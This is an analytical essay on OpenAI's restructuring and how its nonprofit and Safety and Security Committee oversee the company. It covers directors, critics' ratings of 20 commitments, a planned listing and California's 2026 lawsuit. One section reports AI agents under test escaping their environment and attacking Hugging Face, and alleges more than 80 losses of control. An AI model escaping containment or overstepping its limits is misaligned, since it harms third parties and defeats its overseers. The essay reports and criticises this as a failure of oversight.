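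Some evidence suggests that the terms were fair. Jennings's office reportedly hired its own financial advisers, and Whitmer noted that her agreement not to object depended on the advisers finding the price fair to the nonprofit. He therefore doubted that the warrant could be "embarrassingly small", but also doubted that it matched the caps. In August 2025, The Midas Project and Not for Private Gain's lead authors helped organise an open letter calling for more transparency about the restructuring. More than 100 experts, former employees, public figures and groups signed it, according to Encode (2025), an advocacy group.

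Investors took the May announcement calmly. SoftBank said that "nothing has really changed", and one investor told The Information that the plan was the "best outcome given the parameters that exist right now". Critics can read this as a sign that the nonprofit's control would not hurt investors. But OpenAI was about to remove the caps on their returns, and investors may have thought it reasonable to accept some real nonprofit control in exchange.

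### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing the outcome with different alternatives. In November Whitmer said it was certainly better than the December 2024 plan but harder to call a great deal compared with the old structure. Whitmer also called it "just a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been". Not for Private Gain called the nonprofit's new powers "a significant downgrade" from managing the company. Mowshowitz compared those celebrating to someone who celebrates after talking a mugger into taking only half their money.

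Whitmer conceded that there is a reasonable argument for preferring the new structure to the old one. A listener had suggested that the nonprofit's sweeping powers had been a fiction for years, and that narrower powers might matter more now that two attorneys general were watching. That defence conflicts with much of OpenAI's own account, because Taylor (2025) wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit "remains in control", which implies that it was in control before.

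Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, agreed with the listener about the past but drew the opposite conclusion. In Public Citizen's *New OpenAI Restructuring Subordinating Nonprofit to For-profit is 'Impermissible'*, he said the nonprofit was already at the "beck and call" of the business and the restructuring would entrench this. His objection is more radical than Whitmer's. Bringing back the operating agreement would not meet it, because the nonprofit would have to become independent of the company it is supposed to control.

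The sides also mean different things by control. Whitmer himself said that most lawyers who read "retain control" would expect the power to hire and fire directors, so OpenAI was using the word in a normal sense. His own test was whether the mission takes priority over profit and whether someone can enforce that priority, and a nonprofit that appoints every director can still fail it.

The difference is more serious because the two boards overlap. At first they shared every director except Kolter. Not for Private Gain argued that if most of the shared directors are loyal mainly to the company, the nonprofit's power to hire and fire directors is "effectively meaningless" as a check. That power would mainly strengthen those directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft.

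Whitmer noted that overlapping boards are common in corporate groups and can help, since directors who take their duty to the nonprofit seriously can impose a decision on the company without much friction. But he doubted that even conscientious people could consistently keep the two roles separate. He would have preferred about two people to serve on both boards, but the October terms allow all but two directors to do so.

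Several directors also had business interests connected with OpenAI. Wiblin mentioned Taylor, whose start-up sells services built on AI models, including OpenAI's, and Adam D'Angelo, whose company resells access to such models. The October terms require most of the company's directors to be independent but let the company's board decide who qualifies. Such interests do not determine how a director will vote, since D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. He also sits on the four-member SSC, which had no permanent staff in November 2025. All of its members except Kolter are also directors of the company, so if they halted a release in their role as nonprofit directors, they would be blocking a product that their own company wanted to sell.

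## How the nonprofit has used its control since October 2025

The best evidence that the nonprofit uses its power over the company comes from Musk's lawsuit, which went to trial in the spring of 2026. On 12 May Kolter, the chair of the SSC, testified that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions it had asked for more information before its final review, which delayed the model, and that it had met no pushback. Not for Private Gain (2026) quoted this testimony as an encouraging sign in a September review of how far OpenAI had kept to the October agreements.

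If Kolter is right, the committee does more than approve whatever the company submits. But in his quoted answers, he doesn't say which models the committee delayed, when, why or for how long. The dates matter because the committee got its remit in September 2024, more than a year before the restructuring, so one or both delays may have happened under the old structure, when the nonprofit still managed the company. The lack of pushback could mean that the company accepts the committee's authority, or that the committee has never asked for a delay that did the company much harm.

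Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he replied that it was "not a research organization" but a "grantmaking organization", and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety". Not for Private Gain described a worrying gap between this answer and the October agreements. That infers a lot from an answer about research staff, since the SSC's job is to check the company's safety work, not to do its own. Still, it is odd that Taylor credited the company alone with ensuring safety when the SSC, a committee of the nonprofit's board, can overrule it.

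The nonprofit's hiring fits Taylor's description. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. The hires it has announced work on grants or general operations. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads its programme on AI resilience, and Jacob Trefethen leads the one on life sciences. The nonprofit planned to give away at least $1 billion within a year, about 0.5% of the value of its shares.

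Not for Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone on the nonprofit's staff supports the SSC, whose members are all part-time directors. The company must lend staff to the nonprofit when the nonprofit reasonably needs them, so the committee may have help that isn't publicly known, but those staff would be checking their own employer's work. The nonprofit also had no chief executive in September. Its website did not mention one on 1 October, and no appointment was publicly known by early December.

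### The critics' scores for 20 commitments

In the September review, Whitmer and four co-authors assessed each of the 20 commitments. They had opposed the restructuring and had access only to public information, so their scores are informed criticism rather than an audit.

| Rating in September 2026 | Number | Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Headquarters in California; Class N powers; unchanged mission; published Charter; SSC's power to require safeguards |
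| Presumed compliant | 8 | Duties of the nonprofit's directors; assets held in California; written approvals; SSC's status and approval right; its chair's separate seat; meetings with the attorneys general; advance notice; training for shared directors |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Only the mission counts on safety and security; staff and resources for the nonprofit; majority of independent directors |
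| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Uncertain | 1 | Conflict-of-interest policies and independent committees |
| Not yet due | 2 | Second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board; annual report on the mission |

Thirteen of the 20 ratings are favourable, but most of them are little evidence of whether the nonprofit uses its control. OpenAI gets credit for the Class N shares because the nonprofit still holds them. Of the five "compliant" ratings, only the one for the SSC's power to require safeguards is based on someone using a power, and the evidence for it is Kolter's testimony. "Presumed compliant" mostly means that there is no public evidence of a breach. For example, the group saw no sign that the company had taken any step that needs the nonprofit's written approval, so the nonprofit may never have had occasion to use that power.

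Not for Private Gain counted the mission commitment as kept because the mission had not changed since the restructuring. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the deal, is less generous and faults OpenAI for dropping the word "safety" from its mission statement during the restructuring.

The doubts about independent directors depend on the meaning of "independent". Altman is the only director who works for the company, so OpenAI easily passes if the definition excludes only employees. But by the group's count, six of the nine directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market in September, and only three would be independent if every such tie disqualified a director. The company's board, which decides who counts as independent, has not published its reasoning.

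OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy or confirmed that the three required committees of independent directors exist. The *Report Card* cites OpenAI's $20 billion contract with Cerebras, signed about two months after the restructuring, as an example of why the policy matters. According to documents from the Musk trial, Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held personal stakes in Cerebras. The stakes alone do not show that any of the three influenced the deal, but outsiders cannot tell what OpenAI did to prevent such influence.

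### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI did not realise its agents were responsible until Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI, as a group of state attorneys general noted in *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI had several earlier chances to step in. On 27 June its responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed the tests. Not for Private Gain argues that these were the kind of safety and security decisions over which the nonprofit kept its power, and cites the incident as its main reason for doubting that the company considers only the mission in such decisions.

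That doubt seems premature. The duty to ignore shareholders' interests applies to the company's directors, and there is no public evidence that any director made these decisions or considered profit in making them. Staff who misread a warning sign may have done so through carelessness rather than greed.

The incident is a better test of the SSC, whose remit covers the company's safety practices during development as well as at release. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the warning signs. If it did, it apparently let the tests continue. Otherwise, either the company failed to tell its overseers what they most needed to know, or the committee had never asked for such reports. Kolter's testimony describes a committee that steps in when it reviews finished models, and the attack happened before that stage.

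When OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, it said the SSC would oversee the investigation. The SSC is the right body under the October agreements, but a thorough investigation would also have to cover the committee's own oversight. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents by 9 September, according to a TechCrunch report that Ammon News republished as *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026).

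By then OpenAI had also released Astra, a model it had classed as having critical cyber capabilities, the top level on its risk scale. Since the SSC has the final say on releases, it presumably approved this one. In August OpenAI had paused part of Astra's training and testing until it could move the work to more secure systems. The pause shows that the company will accept some delay for security, but it doesn't show whether the SSC was involved.

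OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the document it uses to decide when a model is safe to release, also shows little nonprofit influence. OpenAI promised to review the framework at least once a year but had not updated it since April 2025. The September review notes that the framework still did not reflect the split between the nonprofit and the company, or the SSC's power to halt a release. The SSC can use that power anyway, but employees would not learn of it from the framework. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would revise the document in response to the attack.

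### New directors and a missing report

The nonprofit has used its power to appoint directors. In July 2026, David Vélez, chief executive of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the bank BNY, joined the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. Both banks are OpenAI customers. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connected their arrival with a possible stock market listing in 2027. There is no public sign that the nonprofit has used its power to dismiss a director.

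On 9 September, Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and its Safety and Security Committee, the OpenAI Foundation announced. Christiano led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human intentions until 2021. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board, so his appointment met the requirement for a second director who serves only the nonprofit, ahead of the 28 October deadline.

Christiano has criticized OpenAI publicly. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he estimated a 4% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within a year and a 15% risk within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He also said he was encouraged by how seriously the SSC's other members and OpenAI's leaders took the problem.

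The *Report Card* accuses OpenAI of doing "the bare minimum" at "the last minute". "The last minute" is unfair, since OpenAI had seven weeks to spare, but "the bare minimum" is partly fair. The nonprofit's board now has 11 members, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. Kolter and Christiano would need four more votes for a majority on the nonprofit's board. They are in a much stronger position on the SSC, which had four members before Christiano joined. If nobody has left and the committee decides by majority, they need only one more vote to halt a release.

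Christiano thinks the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The company's first annual report on its progress towards the mission would be an obvious place for the SSC to show them. The report was presumably due by late October 2026, a year after the agreements, but no report had come to light by early December.

Not for Private Gain had asked the company to use the report to explain:

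- what it counts as a safety and security decision;
- when the SSC has delayed a model or demanded safeguards;
- what the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack;
- how much money and staff it has;
- how directors who sit on both boards handle conflicts between their duties.

The agreements do not clearly require this much detail. A report on medical breakthroughs and wider access to ChatGPT might satisfy them without adding to what the public knows about the nonprofit's oversight.

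### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Bonta sued both the nonprofit and the company over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how well it controlled them. He blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". A year earlier, in the California Department of Justice's statement on the restructuring, he had said the concessions his office had won would ensure that "safety will be prioritized".

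The lawsuit does not appear to be an attempt to enforce those concessions. Its caption cites California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful and deceptive business practices, and the state's public nuisance law, which lets courts order an end to conditions that endanger the public. Both are general laws, so Bonta could bring such claims against an AI company that had never been connected to a charity. In his opening allegations, he does not mention the October 2025 agreements. He also treats the nonprofit and the company as a single "OpenAI" and does not explain what the nonprofit itself did wrong.

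Suing under general law was probably easier for Bonta. To show that the company's directors had broken their duty on safety, he would have to prove what they considered when they made a decision, whereas a public nuisance claim lets him concentrate on the danger itself. The suit also shows that the state still had power over the company after the nonprofit stopped managing it, so critics who thought otherwise were too pessimistic. But a lawsuit after an attack is a poor substitute for a nonprofit that prevents one, and any penalty the nonprofit has to pay would come out of the charitable assets that Bonta's office is supposed to protect.

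Bonta also alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents, and answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. The October agreements had promised his office regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders. The discussions at these meetings are not public, but if Bonta's account is right, they have not given him the safety information he needs.

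To show how urgent the problem is, his complaint quotes a warning about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". The complaint attributes the warning to current and former OpenAI employees, but it comes from the statement that Christiano, one of the nonprofit's directors, made on joining the board.

No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's formal answer was not yet due in early December, because California gives defendants 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint. In August, OpenAI called the attack a potential loss-of-control "warning shot". It later urged California's governor to strengthen the state's AI safety law with shutdown controls and independent audits, according to the *Report Card*.

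### What a stock market listing could change

On 8 June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing, aiming for a valuation of more than $1 trillion, according to the investment research firm Sacra. In September, Altman ruled out a listing that year, citing concerns about AI safety. Because the filing is confidential, the public cannot learn from it what will happen to the Class N shares or the SSC. The company had not amended its certificate by September, so the nonprofit's rights stayed as they were when the restructuring closed until at least then.

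The trial and the planned listing led some critics to ask for new terms. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition critical of the restructuring, wrote to Bonta about them. Teri Olle, who directs one of its member groups, said in a press release from the Economic Security Project that Bonta needed to "revisit his agreement with OpenAI".

If the banks or new investors wanted weaker Class N rights before a listing, the nonprofit would have to agree and give Bonta 21 days' notice first. The nonprofit's board would decide, and nine of its 11 members also serve the company that wants to list. The SSC's right to approve safety decisions comes from a separate, unpublished contract, and changing it is not among the steps that require notice. Weakening that right would breach the October agreements, but the attorneys general might find out only afterwards.

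Fundraising has already diluted the nonprofit's ordinary shares. In March 2026 the company raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not for Private Gain calculates that if the company issued new shares for the whole amount, the nonprofit's stake fell from 26% to about 22.3%. With one vote per share, investors would then need about 86% of the votes the nonprofit doesn't hold to remove a director against its wishes, down from 90%. If the company issued more shares, equal to a tenth of the enlarged company, the nonprofit's stake would fall to about 20%.

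Listing would also let many more shareholders sue over how the directors balance profit against the mission. While OpenAI is private, bringing such a case takes 2% of its shares, which were worth about $17 billion at its March valuation. Once it is listed, $2 million worth would be enough. A foundation or wealthy former employee who thought the directors were neglecting the mission could then afford a large enough stake to sue, as could a hedge fund that thought they were neglecting profit.
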